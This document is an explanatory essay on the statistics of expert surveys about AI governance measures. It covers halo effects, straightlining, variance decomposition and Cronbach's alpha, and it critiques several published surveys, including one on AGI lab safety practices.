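# Why experts rate many AI governance measures alike, and how surveys can tell the measures apart

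## What experts are asked, and what it means to rate measures alike

AI governance covers the laws, standards and company practices meant to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Researchers and officials have proposed far more of these than any government could take up at once. A measure here is a single policy or company practice that survey respondents assess, such as third-party audits or incident reporting. Few measures have a track record against the worst harms, because those harms have not happened, so researchers ask a panel of experts to rate each measure on a list. The ratings are often high and close together, which makes it hard to know whether the experts found the measures equally good or never weighed them one by one.

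A respondent might say that audits, incident reporting and licensing would each cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 20%. In an audit, outside specialists inspect a company's models and safety practices. Incident reporting obliges a company to tell an authority when a system causes harm or nearly does. Licensing requires a developer to get government permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. The three measures work at different moments and through different people, so the identical estimates need some explanation.

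The respondent may have thought hard about it. Perhaps they believe that a catastrophe would most likely grow out of a danger that the company knew about and outsiders did not, and that each measure would expose about one such danger in five. In that case the tie is useful information, and a policymaker should pick whichever measure is cheapest. (It still leaves open what the three would do together. If they work independently, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the risk remains. If they all expose the same dangers, 80% remains.)

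Or the respondent thinks that AI companies need more regulation, and expressed that view as 20% because the form required a number. This respondent might well give 20% to a fourth measure with little bearing on catastrophe, such as labels on AI-generated pictures. The policymaker would then learn where one expert stands on regulation, but not which regulation to choose. Alternatively, the respondent may have typed 20 into the first box, thought it looked reasonable, and repeated it to finish the form.

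The three numbers are the same in every case, so a researcher needs the respondent's reasons, their answers to other items, or statistical tests on individual answers to tell the cases apart. The researcher is trying to assess discrimination between measures, which is the extent to which one respondent gives different measures different ratings for stable reasons. The reasons must be stable because someone who answers at random also gives different ratings, but would give other ones next week.

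### Should it happen, would it work, and by how much?

Experts in surveys answer three kinds of questions about a measure: whether somebody should adopt it, whether it would be effective, and how much it would change the probability of a harm. The answers are not interchangeable, though people often cite them as if they were.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) asked the adoption question directly. It had 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society rate 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. These labs are companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Experts gave each statement an agreement rating, also called a Likert rating, from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2). Third-party model audits averaged 1.8, and reporting safety incidents averaged 1.7.

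A policymaker can learn from this which proposals experts would resist and which ones they do not know enough about to judge, but not how much benefit they expect from each. One person may strongly agree with a practice because it would prevent disasters, another because it is cheap and does no damage. Respondents also do not have to choose between measures, such as giving up incident reporting to get audits. The authors did not ask for reasons, and they suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement. That seems right, because it is easy to favour audits when nobody has said who does them, how often, or with what powers.

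A survey's wording can also presume that a measure is a good idea. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) collected agreement ratings on 98 statements about thresholds in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Thresholds are predefined points above which an AI system needs further safeguards. The researchers never asked directly whether thresholds were a good idea, and they warn that the survey may have implied that they were.

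Experts can want a measure without thinking it can happen, and asking only whether it "should" happen doesn't separate the two judgments. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), 24 US experts judged 11 categories of measures on desirability and feasibility, and mandatory audits ended up among the least promising. This shows that experts don't rate every listed measure highly. It doesn't necessarily contradict the 1.8 above, because a company commissioning an audit and a law compelling one are different measures, and the panels were also different.

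The effectiveness question is narrower. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would be effective, assuming good law and good enforcement. They chose this assumption to keep politics out of the answers, and they state that agreeing a measure would be effective is not the same as supporting its adoption. As a result, a measure that would fail under half-hearted enforcement can score as well as one that would still work, and a policymaker who expects such enforcement would want to know which is which.

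"Effective" also doesn't specify how large the effect must be. *Expert Survey* (2025), which covers technical research areas and not governance measures, comes closer to specifying a size. It defines the importance of an area as agreement that solving its core problems would "significantly reduce" the risk of an AI harm that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion. This definition specifies the harm but not the size of the reduction, so an expert who has a 10% cut in mind and one who has a 60% cut in mind can both tick "strongly agree".

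Uuk and colleagues partly addressed this by also asking respondents for their top ten measures. This is a comparative format, which makes respondents choose between measures or order them instead of rating each alone. Even a respondent who agrees that all 27 measures would work has to leave 17 out of the top ten.

The clearest model for the probability question comes from outside AI. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters, generalist forecasters selected for a record of accurate predictions. Participants estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and then how a given policy would change that estimate. They were asked to count only what the policy itself would cause. For example, an arms control treaty between the USA and Russia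 would be good news partly because the two countries had managed to sign it, and participants were to leave that part out.

The instruction matters a good deal for AI measures because governments that impose strict audits or licensing probably take AI seriously. A respondent who factors in this good news will credit every measure with it, and the ratings will become more alike even if the respondent has a clear view of how each measure works.

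Answers to the probability question have a unit, so a policymaker can compare them and weigh them against costs, but they don't show which policies experts want. In the nuclear study, the median expert estimated that failsafe reviews (checks by each nuclear state for ways its weapons could go off by accident or mistake) would cut the risk by 20%, and the median estimate for a policy on AI in nuclear command systems was the same. Yet when experts ranked nine policies by how much they wanted them implemented, the reviews had an average rank of 3.8 and the AI policy 4.6. When they ranked the policies by where $500 million should go, the averages were almost equal, at 3.5 and 3.6. Equal medians can hide differences between individuals, so these results don't prove that the same people judged the two policies equally effective and still preferred one. They do show that experts' preferences can't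 be inferred from their risk estimates, or the reverse.

The probability question also takes longer to answer. The median participant in the nuclear study spent nine hours on two surveys. The median respondent to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* spent 11 minutes, or about fifteen seconds on each of about 45 ratings. But asking for a probability doesn't guarantee careful thought, since the respondent who gave three answers of 20% was answering a probability question.

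### Twenty percent of what?

The baseline risk is the probability a respondent assigns to the harm if nobody adopts the measure. The risk effect is how much the respondent thinks the measure would change that probability. The relative risk is the probability with the measure divided by the baseline risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert put it at 10% if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and at 2% if progress is slow. These figures only stand in for a baseline risk, because the experts were not asked to imagine that any measure was absent. Suppose an expert starts from 10% and thinks that audits would reduce the risk to 8%. The risk effect is a fall of 2 percentage points, and the relative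 risk is 8/10, or 0.8, which is the "20% cut" of the opening case. An expert who starts from 2% and also gives a relative risk of 0.8 ends at 1.6%, a risk effect of only 0.4 points. The two experts may agree entirely on how audits work, but their estimates of how much risk audits remove differ fivefold.

Falls in probability can also be nearly equal while the relative risks differ. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the probability of catastrophe over five years, first under business as usual and then with "pragmatic mitigations". The mean probability fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive races between developers. Both falls are a little under ten percentage points, but the relative risks are about 0.56 and 0.42. They note that a higher baseline leaves more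 room to fall.

Neither number can be attributed to a single measure, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations brief and accept that experts may have imagined different packages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* has a similar limitation. In a scenario where AI lets half of all non-experts make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% with both protection of AI models against misuse and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. This is a large drop, but the two figures don't show how much each safeguard contributed to it.

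The survey question also needs to define the harm. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 5% for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year, assuming rapid AI progress. Incident reporting might help a lot with the smaller event and hardly at all with the larger, so if the question says only "catastrophe", respondents may rate the measure with different events in mind.

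Even careful authors can confuse relative risk with risk reduction. The summary of the nuclear study gives the superforecasters' "relative risk" for two policies as 15% and 10%, but the results show relative risks of 0.85 and 0.9. A relative risk of 15% would mean that the policy removed 85% of the danger, not 15%. A respondent in a hurry could easily make the same mistake.

### Attitude, halo and straightlining

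When ratings look suspiciously alike, people tend to call this a halo effect. They use the term for three patterns that have different causes and create different problems.

One is the general attitude effect, in which a respondent's overall view of regulation raises or lowers all of their ratings together. For example, an expert who welcomes regulation might rate audits, incident reporting and licensing at 5, 4 and 5 out of 5, while a colleague who distrusts it gives them 3, 2 and 3. Subtracting each person's average rating leaves identical scores, which shows that they hold the same relative opinion of the measures. That information is lost when ratings reach the end of the scale. A stronger supporter of regulation might give all three measures a 5, which hides any difference they saw between them. Some respondents may also have no views on the individual measures beyond their general attitude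 to regulation.

The halo effect proper occurs when an overall impression of one thing affects ratings of its separate qualities. For example, an expert who likes audits and dislikes licensing might rate audits as effective, cheap and easy to introduce, and licensing as useless, ruinously expensive and impossible to introduce. A halo can make measures look more different than the respondent has reason to think they are, so a wide spread of ratings does not rule one out. It can also hide trade-offs, such as the possibility that licensing is both the most effective option and the most costly. A survey with one rating per measure cannot reveal a halo, because it has no ratings of separate qualities to compare.

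Both patterns could come from the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge something's risks and benefits by how good or bad it feels. Feelings about regulation in general would make ratings of all the measures rise or fall together, and feelings about audits would do the same to ratings of audits' different qualities. Psychological experiments offer evidence on how strong this effect is, but mostly from fields other than AI governance.

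Straightlining is giving the same or nearly the same answer to every item in a list to save effort, regardless of how one feels about the items. For example, on the fortieth item, a tired respondent might tick "somewhat agree" for licensing, having just ticked it for a statement that governments should never license AI. Long lists give people a reason to do this. Of the 166 experts who took part in the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 116 completed it, but the completion figure doesn't show how many of those 116 had stopped reading the items.

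High agreement across the board is good evidence that experts want something done. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* calls its high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because the survey was meant to provide a foundation for later standards. But the paper also suggests that US regulators and legislators can use the findings to prioritize between policy interventions. For that, the ratings have to differ between measures, however high they are overall. Average ratings do range from 0.4 to 1.9, but a majority of respondents strongly agreed with 28 of the 50 practices. A legislature with the time and political capital for only two or three of those 28 would have to choose based on differences of about a tenth of a point, without knowing whether these reflect how the practices work.

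## How to measure whether respondents tell measures apart

Suppose that three experts estimate by what percentage each of four measures would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe.

| | Audits | Incident reporting | Content labels | Licensing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 21.25 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expert C | 40 | 35 | 40 | 40 | 38.75 |
| Average | 21.67 | 20 | 21.67 | 23.33 | 21.67 |

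B never varies, and A and C each depart from their usual answer once. A simple model splits every answer into four parts:

x_ij = m + a_i + b_j + e_ij

Here x_ij is respondent i's answer about measure j, and m is the average of all twelve answers. The respondent level, a_i, is respondent i's average minus m. The measure effect, b_j, is measure j's average minus m. The remainder, e_ij, is the part of the answer that m, a_i and b_j don't explain. For example, respondent A's answer of 25 for licensing is 21.67 − 0.42 + 1.67 + 2.08.

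We can compare the parts by squaring each answer's distance from m and adding up the squares, which gives 2,317. Respondent levels account for 2,279 of this (98.4%), measure effects for 17 (0.7%) and the remainder for 21 (0.9%). Knowing who gave an answer in this table therefore helps a lot in guessing it, and knowing which measure it was about as well would add almost nothing.

Even the 0.7% is too high, because the measures' averages would have differed a little if the experts had varied their answers at random. In a table of this size, differences between measures would make up about a third of the variation within respondents by chance alone. Here they make up 44%, which with three respondents is no evidence that any measure is better than another.

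Measures can account for a small share of the squares even when respondents tell them apart. Three other experts might answer 1, 2, 3, 4, then 11, 12, 13, 14, then 41, 42, 43, 44. They agree exactly on the order of the measures and the gaps between them, yet the measures account for only 0.4% of the squares because the experts' levels are so far apart. Their remainder is zero, so measure effects explain all of the variation within respondents. Researchers should therefore also report the share of within-respondent variation that measure effects explain, and the size of the gaps.

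The respondent level is hard to interpret. C may believe that regulation works nearly eight times as well as B believes it does, or C may just tend to give larger numbers. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* splits ratings in a similar way. It treats this component as ambiguous for the same reason and draws no conclusions about personal taste from it.

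### Noise, disagreement and misleading averages

The remainder mixes two things that a policymaker would want to keep apart. A's extra 2.08 points for licensing could be a considered opinion about licensing or a slip of the finger. One round of answers can't settle it. If the researcher asks again some weeks later and A again singles out licensing, the opinion is probably real. If A now gives 25 to audits and 20 to everything else, it was probably noise. (Asking again after five minutes mostly tests memory.)

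Language models that grade essays are easier to question repeatedly, because each request can start afresh. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded 977 Brazilian exam essays three times each. Differences in the models' overall severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance, stable disagreements about particular essays for 14.3%, and changes from one repetition to the next for 7.8%. A single round of grading would have combined the last two into a remainder of about 22%. A reader could easily have dismissed all of it as noise, even though nearly two thirds was stable disagreement.

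People can disagree with each other and still be consistent in their own ratings. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how dominant a face looked correlated on average 0.62 with their own earlier ratings, but only 0.37 with other people's. Similar figures for AI governance measures would mean that individual experts had consistent views about each measure, but that those views differed between experts.

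Published averages can hide experts' views about which measures work better. Suppose one expert expects audits to cut the risk by 40% and licensing by 10%, and another expects the reverse. Both measures average 25%. The respondent levels and measure effects are all zero, so the remainder contains all of the experts' disagreement. A reader who saw only these averages might conclude that the experts couldn't tell audits from licensing.

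McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023), in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, give an example of an average that describes almost nobody. At a livestock show in 1906, the crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox was exactly right, at 1,197 pounds, but only one person had guessed that number. They also surveyed 588 laypeople and 244 researchers, and found that most take a statement about what "people judged" to describe most of the participants. They recommend counting respondents, so alongside the average ratings for audits and licensing, a survey can report how many respondents rated audits higher, how many rated licensing higher, and how many rated them equally.

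A survey can count how many respondents tell two measures apart only if the same people rate both. McManus and colleagues recount an experiment by Birnbaum in which some people rated how large the number 9 is and others rated 221. The 9 received higher ratings, presumably because people compared it with other small numbers. A researcher who splits a long list of AI measures between groups of respondents runs the same risk, since the group that rates content labels may never think about licensing.

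### The usual statistics and where they mislead

Researchers who study halo effects mostly summarize how alike ratings are by using either the spread of one set of ratings or the correlation between ratings of different items, according to *Comments on the Measurement of Halo* (Fisicaro and Vance, 1994). Both methods also work for surveys of governance measures.

The spread within a respondent is the standard deviation of that person's answers. It is 2.5 points for A and C, and zero for B. The zero shows that B's answers did not distinguish the measures. A large spread is weaker evidence that a respondent did distinguish them, because random answers also produce one. A small spread can also hide a strong opinion. Someone who expects cuts of 1% and 3% from two measures thinks that one is three times as good as the other.

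The average correlation between items shows whether respondents who rate one measure highly also rate the others highly. In the opening table it is 0.99. But a correlation doesn't depend on the average of each item, so it can't detect the measure effects. The experts who answered 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on have perfect correlations between items, yet they also tell the measures apart perfectly. Correlations between respondents don't depend on how high or low each respondent's ratings are overall. All of Sunkavalli's models had similar correlations with human graders, between 0.47 and 0.56, although the harshest model scored the essays 219 points lower than the most lenient, on a scale of 1,000.

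Cronbach's alpha combines the average correlation, r, with the number of items, k. Alkhadim (2022), in *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, gives the standardized version as:

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the opening table, alpha is above 0.99. Alpha also rises with the number of items. If the average correlation is a modest 0.3, alpha is 0.63 for 4 items, 0.92 for 27 and 0.98 for 98, the number of statements in the 2025 survey on thresholds by Schuett and colleagues. *Coefficient Alpha* shows with educational data that a test covering several different things can reach a high alpha if it has enough items.

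Repetitive wording also raises alpha. In Alkhadim's example, 37 students answered a questionnaire with three statements about wanting to do better than their classmates. Alpha was 0.899, and it fell to 0.793 after a correction for overlapping content. The correction is rough because it treats a computed similarity score for two sentences as a correlation between answers. Still, the problem is easy to see in a list with separate entries for "third-party audits" and "independent evaluations".

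A more basic objection is that test designers use alpha to check whether the items together rank *people* reliably, whereas a policymaker wants to rank measures. The twelve scores in the opening table rank the three experts very reliably, from B up to C, but they rank the measures much less reliably. Swapping the rows and columns, so that the experts become the items and the measures become the cases, gives an alpha of only 0.375. This calculation uses raw scores because B's answers don't vary and so can't be standardized.

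Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the items that captures the most variation between respondents. When every pair of k items has the same positive correlation r, this first component captures a share (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation. The share is more than 99% in the opening table, where the correlations are nearly equal. Two opposed camps can produce a large share just as well as the single underlying attitude that people often infer from it. If half of the experts rate laws highly and voluntary commitments poorly, and the other half do the reverse, the first component again captures nearly all the variation, although each expert rates the two kinds of measure very differently. The weights reveal this pattern, because laws and commitments get opposite signs. With only two items, the first component's share is always at least half.

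Researchers can also remove each respondent's overall level, for example by subtracting the respondent's mean from each answer, and then examine the remaining correlations. If ratings of audits and incident reporting still correlate positively, respondents may see them as the same kind of measure. However, centring makes each person's answers add up to zero, so one answer can be above that person's mean only if another is below it. With k equally variable items, the average remaining correlation is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.33 for four measures and exactly −1 for two. A researcher who expects zero would mistake these negative correlations for evidence that respondents see the measures as opposed.

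### Comparing answers with the truth

None of these statistics measures whether the respondents are right. Cronbach (1954) analyzed the components of accuracy when the truth is known in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, and published the analysis as an article in 1955. He examined studies in which a judge predicted how other people would answer a questionnaire, and researchers treated the total error as a score for "empathy". He showed algebraically that this score mixes four abilities, which have close counterparts in a survey that asks how much each of several measures would reduce each of several harms.

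| Component | Predicting people's answers | Estimating the effects of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | Getting the overall average right | Knowing how well measures work on average |
| Differential elevation | Knowing who gives higher answers overall | Knowing which measures work best overall |
| Stereotype accuracy | Knowing which items get higher answers | Knowing which harms are easiest to reduce |
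| Differential accuracy | Knowing who departs from the norm on which item | Knowing which measure suits which harm |

With a single harm, only elevation and differential elevation remain, so someone who happens to use the right part of the scale can look accurate without knowing which measure is best. Conversely, some people who seem unable to discriminate may just lack a reference point. In a study Cronbach cites, judges estimated how many people would pass various test questions. The poorest judges' estimates correlated 0.56 with the real results, and 0.73 after the researchers told them how hard a few of the questions were. The best judges improved only from 0.73 to 0.77.

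Cronbach also asked how widely a judge's estimates should vary. Let s be the standard deviation of the judge's estimates, t the standard deviation of the true values and r the correlation between the two. The average squared error in differential elevation is then s² + t² − 2rst, which is smallest when s = rt. Suppose that the true effects of AI measures have a standard deviation of 10 points and that an expert's estimates have a correlation of 0.3 with them. The average squared error is 140 if the expert's estimates also have a standard deviation of 10 points, 100 if they are all identical, and 91 if they have the ideal standard deviation of 3 points. An expert who knows something about the differences between measures can therefore be less accurate when exaggerating them than when rating every measure the same.

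Nobody can calculate these components for AI catastrophes because the true effects are unknown. But the result is still a good reason not to use spread as a score for expertise.

### Baselines and ceilings

Respondents can also agree about every measure and still appear to be following a general attitude. Suppose three experts put the baseline risk at 2%, 20% and 50%, and all expect audits to cut it by 10% and licensing by 30%. If the survey asks for the reduction in percentage points, they will answer 0.2, 2 and 5 for audits and 0.6, 6 and 15 for licensing, so the experts who give higher answers for one measure also give higher answers for the other.

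| Baseline risk | Reduction from audits | Reduction from licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 20% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 15 points |

Each number for licensing is three times the number for audits, so the correlation between the two columns is exactly 1. The variance model puts 62% of the squares between respondents and 15% in the remainder, which looks like a strong general attitude with some disagreement on top. In fact the experts disagree only about how likely the catastrophe is. (The 98% in the opening table cannot have this cause, because those answers were relative cuts already.)

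Logarithms remove the artefact. The risk with a measure is the baseline risk times the relative risk, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(risk with measure) = ln(baseline risk) + ln(relative risk)

Subtracting the logarithm of the baseline leaves ln(0.9) = −0.105 for audits and ln(0.7) = −0.357 for licensing for all three experts, so all of the remaining variation is between the measures. The relative risks, 0.9 and 0.7, would work equally well in this example, but logarithms suit an additive model better. Two measures that each halve the risk contribute −0.69 apiece, and if they work independently, their combined effect is the sum.

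Logarithms don't remove a real general attitude. An expert who thinks every measure works well will still have large values for all of them. Logarithms also can't be taken of a zero answer, and they magnify rounding errors. The expert with the 2% baseline expects 1.8% with audits and 1.4% with licensing. A form that accepts only whole percentages rounds these to 2% and 1%, so audits appear to do nothing and licensing appears to halve the risk.

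Agreement scales can't record a view stronger than "strongly agree", and a large part of the panel can be at that limit. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, the highest average for any practice was 1.9 out of a possible 2. Every answer below "strongly agree" scores at least one point less, so roughly nine in ten or more of those who rated that practice must have given the maximum.

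A ceiling effect can also make the correlation misleading. Suppose that 47 of 50 experts give two measures the top rating, one marks down only the first measure, and two mark down only the second. The correlation between the measures is −0.03, as if the experts had judged them independently, even though 47 of the 50 gave both the same rating. Researchers should therefore check the spread within each respondent's ratings, or simply count the ties, before interpreting any correlation.

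### How many ratings a respondent really supplies

Correlated answers contain less information than their number suggests. Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 measures, which makes 2,052 ratings if everyone answered everything. To estimate how far experts believe in such measures in general, a researcher can't treat these as 2,052 independent opinions. The design effect shows by how much the correlation inflates the variance of the overall average:

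design effect = 1 + (k − 1)r

Here k is the number of ratings per respondent and r is the average correlation between them. The design effect is also the denominator of alpha. With 27 ratings and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 14, so each expert supplies the equivalent of about 1.9 independent ratings (27/14), and the whole panel about 147. At a correlation of 0.9, each expert supplies 1.1. Adding measures to the list hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent ratings per respondent can't exceed 1/r. These correlations are illustrations, and the real one has to be calculated from individual answers.

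For comparisons between measures, however, a high correlation improves precision. When the same people rate audits and licensing, their general enthusiasm cancels out of the difference. If ratings have a standard deviation of one scale point and 76 experts rate both measures, the standard error of the difference is 0.16 points with no correlation, 0.11 with a correlation of 0.5 and 0.05 with a correlation of 0.9. A gap of a tenth of a point could easily arise by chance in the first two cases but would be close to the usual threshold for significance in the last. Straightlining also shrinks the standard error, so the estimated difference can be precise even when respondents haven't considered how the measures differ.

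### Essay graders and AI platforms

Two studies from 2026 show how hard it is to infer a cause from such statistics. Both look for a halo effect across the separate qualities of one thing, and neither concerns AI governance measures.

Sunkavalli tested whether language models show more halo than trained people when they grade several aspects of an essay. A statistical model removed the effects of essay quality, grader severity and aspect difficulty, and the remaining correlation between aspects was the estimate of halo. It averaged 0.26 for language models grading the Brazilian essays and 0.15 for people grading different essays in English. The difference narrowly met the criterion Sunkavalli had set in advance for concluding that the models had more halo.

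Sunkavalli then had the models grade the same English essays on the same aspects as the people, and analysed both groups' scores together for each set of essays. The result reversed, with the humans now getting higher estimates than the models. In one set the models had a median of 0.19 and the two human graders had 0.36 and 0.47. In the other the models had a median of 0.37 and the humans had 0.53 and 0.59. The humans' scores were the same ones that had given estimates between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone.

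A likely reason is that the calculation estimates each essay's true quality from the graders themselves. If the only graders are two people who are both charmed by an essay, the calculation counts their shared impression as quality. When eleven language models are added, it counts the same impression as a departure from the consensus, and therefore as halo. An estimate for an AI expert panel could shift in the same way if the researcher added respondents with a different outlook. Sunkavalli regards the comparison between models and people as unresolved, partly because the second analysis came only after the first result was known. A separate test gives better evidence that a shared impression affected the grades. When six of the models graded each aspect in a separate request, the median remaining correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

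*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) is the other study. A bank's innovation laboratory invited ten suppliers to give live demonstrations of their platforms for building AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. A panel then scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, such as memory, planning and support for common technical standards. Alpha across the nine dimensions was 0.98, and eight of them correlated at 0.93 or higher with the total score. Ali and colleagues argue that scores for such different capabilities should not be so closely correlated, and conclude that a good demonstration had raised all of a platform's scores.

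That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the alpha. Nine items need an average correlation of about 0.84 to reach an alpha of 0.98, so the length of the list doesn't explain the high value. The items could correlate that strongly because some platforms are better than others at nearly everything. The totals ran from 32.0 to 69.2 out of 90, with a wide gap between the top five platforms and the rest. Alpha calculated from the published scores is 0.68 for the top five alone and 0.81 for the bottom five alone. Much of the 0.98 therefore comes from the gap between strong and weak platforms, which could be due to a halo or a real difference in engineering.

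The panel also distinguished between some dimensions. Ease of use had a correlation of only 0.66 with the total, and Microsoft, third overall, scored just 5.00 on it. Letta, a platform that grew out of research on memory, got the highest score for memory despite ranking fifth. The scores are also panel averages, and averaging strengthens correlations by cancelling individual noise. Suppose each person's scores reflect real quality plus independent noise, and one person's scores on two dimensions have a correlation of 0.25. The averages of nine such people would have a correlation of 0.75, even without a halo effect.

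Psychologists found this problem long ago in ratings of employees. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* proposed that applied researchers stop using halo statistics as outcomes, because nobody had managed to separate real correlations between qualities from illusory ones. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated videotaped performances whose qualities were correlated to very different degrees. The real correlation had only a small influence on the correlation in the ratings, and people overestimated it only when it was low. So the bank's high alpha is weak evidence that the platforms' capabilities are correlated. But calling it a halo assumes that they aren't, and the bank had no independent test of that.

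It also could not have corrected the scores by estimating each panel member's susceptibility to halo from an earlier exercise. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, found that such estimates barely carried over when the behaviour being rated changed, with an average stability of about 0.2.

The bank did not keep individual scores, which would have allowed a better test. Everyone on the panel saw the same platform, so its real quality cannot explain why one member scored its memory higher than colleagues did. If that member also scored its planning and technical standards higher than colleagues did, but did not score every platform higher, their impression of one dimension probably influenced their scores on the others.

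## Agreement surveys on AI governance measures

Most surveys of AI governance experts collect agreement ratings and publish them as totals for each measure. These totals can show that a panel as a whole rated some measures above others, but they provide little evidence about whether individual respondents did.

Uuk and colleagues, who ran their own survey in 2024, call *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* the only earlier study of expert consensus on AI safety practices. The earlier survey went out in late April 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It was sent to 92 people, and 51 answered. The researchers drew the survey's 50 practices from what AI companies were already doing or said they planned to do, the research literature, and talks with colleagues. Respondents had to answer the statements on 30 of the practices, and the other 20 were optional.

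On average, the experts agreed with all 50 measures. The overall mean was 1.39 on a scale from −2 to 2, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 answers expressed disagreement. The lowest-rated measure, having labs notify other labs before deploying a powerful model, still averaged 0.4. Excluding 98 "I don't know" answers, nine in ten ratings were "somewhat agree" or "strongly agree", so the experts mostly used only two of the scale's five points.

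The paper reports how many people chose each answer for each practice, which is enough to calculate how much of the variation lies between practices. Differences between practices account for about 13% of the total sum of squares, compared with about 2% expected from chance alone, so the panel did not rate some practices above others just by luck. The remaining 87% is variation between people rating the same practice. It includes general enthusiasm, considered opinions about particular practices, and noise, which can't be separated using the published counts.

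The five practices with the highest averages were risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, safety restrictions on use, and red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. Across these five, only 37 answers were anything other than "strongly agree". If each came from a different person, only 14 of the 51 respondents gave all five practices the top rating. If the same few people gave most of them, as many as 42 did. The published totals therefore can't show whether most of the panel rated one of the five practices lower than the rest or rated all five the same.

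The paper doesn't report how strongly ratings of different practices correlate, but anyone could calculate this from the individual ratings, which the researchers put in a public repository. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis. The public data leave out respondents' sector and gender to protect their identities.

On most practices hardly anyone answered "I don't know", but a quarter of respondents did so for enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risk. This is evidence against mass straightlining, because people who ticked the same column throughout without reading would not have changed their answer for that item. However, agreeing with any of the 50 statements means wanting labs to be more careful or more open, so the survey can't distinguish people who favour caution from people who tend to agree with any statement.

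### Lab staff and everyone else

The effect of respondents' general attitudes should be easiest to see between groups, and the 2023 survey appears to show such an effect. Average agreement was 1.54 among the 25 respondents from AI labs, 1.36 among the 13 from civil society and 1.16 among the 13 academics. Lab staff differed significantly from each of the other two groups overall, but no single practice showed a significant difference between sectors.

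The overall result comes from a Mann-Whitney U test, which pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first has the higher score. With 25 lab staff and 13 academics there are 325 pairs, so U can't be higher than 325, but the paper reports a U of 325,295. The researchers must have compared single ratings instead of people, as if each person's 45 or so answers came from different experts. By the design effect formula, if those answers have an average correlation of 0.3, they carry only about as much information as three independent answers, so the reported p-value of less than 0.001 greatly overstates the evidence.

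The reported U for lab staff and civil society is 1,106,715. U can't exceed the number of pairs of ratings, which would be only 812,500 (1,250 × 650) even if all 38 people had rated all 50 practices. The reported U must be a mistake, or come from a calculation that the paper doesn't describe.

The averages are doubtful too. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* lists each sector's mean rating for each practice in an appendix. Averaged over the 50 practices, these means are 1.42 for lab staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society, which puts academics slightly ahead. The averages for lab staff and academics both differ from those in the main text. The appendix counts 11 academics and the main text 13, which might explain part of the academics' discrepancy, but both count 25 lab staff. Lab staff rated 28 practices higher than the other respondents did and 22 lower,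 a more even split than a generally more favorable group would produce.

The differences on particular practices are more suggestive. Lab staff gave less support to notifying a government before deployment (0.5, against 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for civil society) and to pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities (1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else). They gave more support to letting researchers from rival labs examine a model before release (1.2, against 0.3 for academics and 0.2 for civil society). Lab staff might answer this way if they had thought about what each practice would mean for their own employer, but with groups this small, chance could also have produced these gaps.

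The researchers also looked for distinct groups of respondents by running a clustering algorithm on the ratings together with respondents' gender and sector. It produced four poorly separated clusters, which doesn't support a simple division between regulators and libertarians, or between labs and critics. The result doesn't rule out a general attitude effect, because people who differ only in how strongly they favour safety measures would form a continuum from mild to strong support, and dividing a continuum into clusters also leaves them poorly separated.

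### What broad agreement is worth

The researchers welcomed the broad agreement as a step toward turning company experiments into best practices, then standards, and finally law. In the early stages, it doesn't much matter whether experts prefer audits to red teaming.

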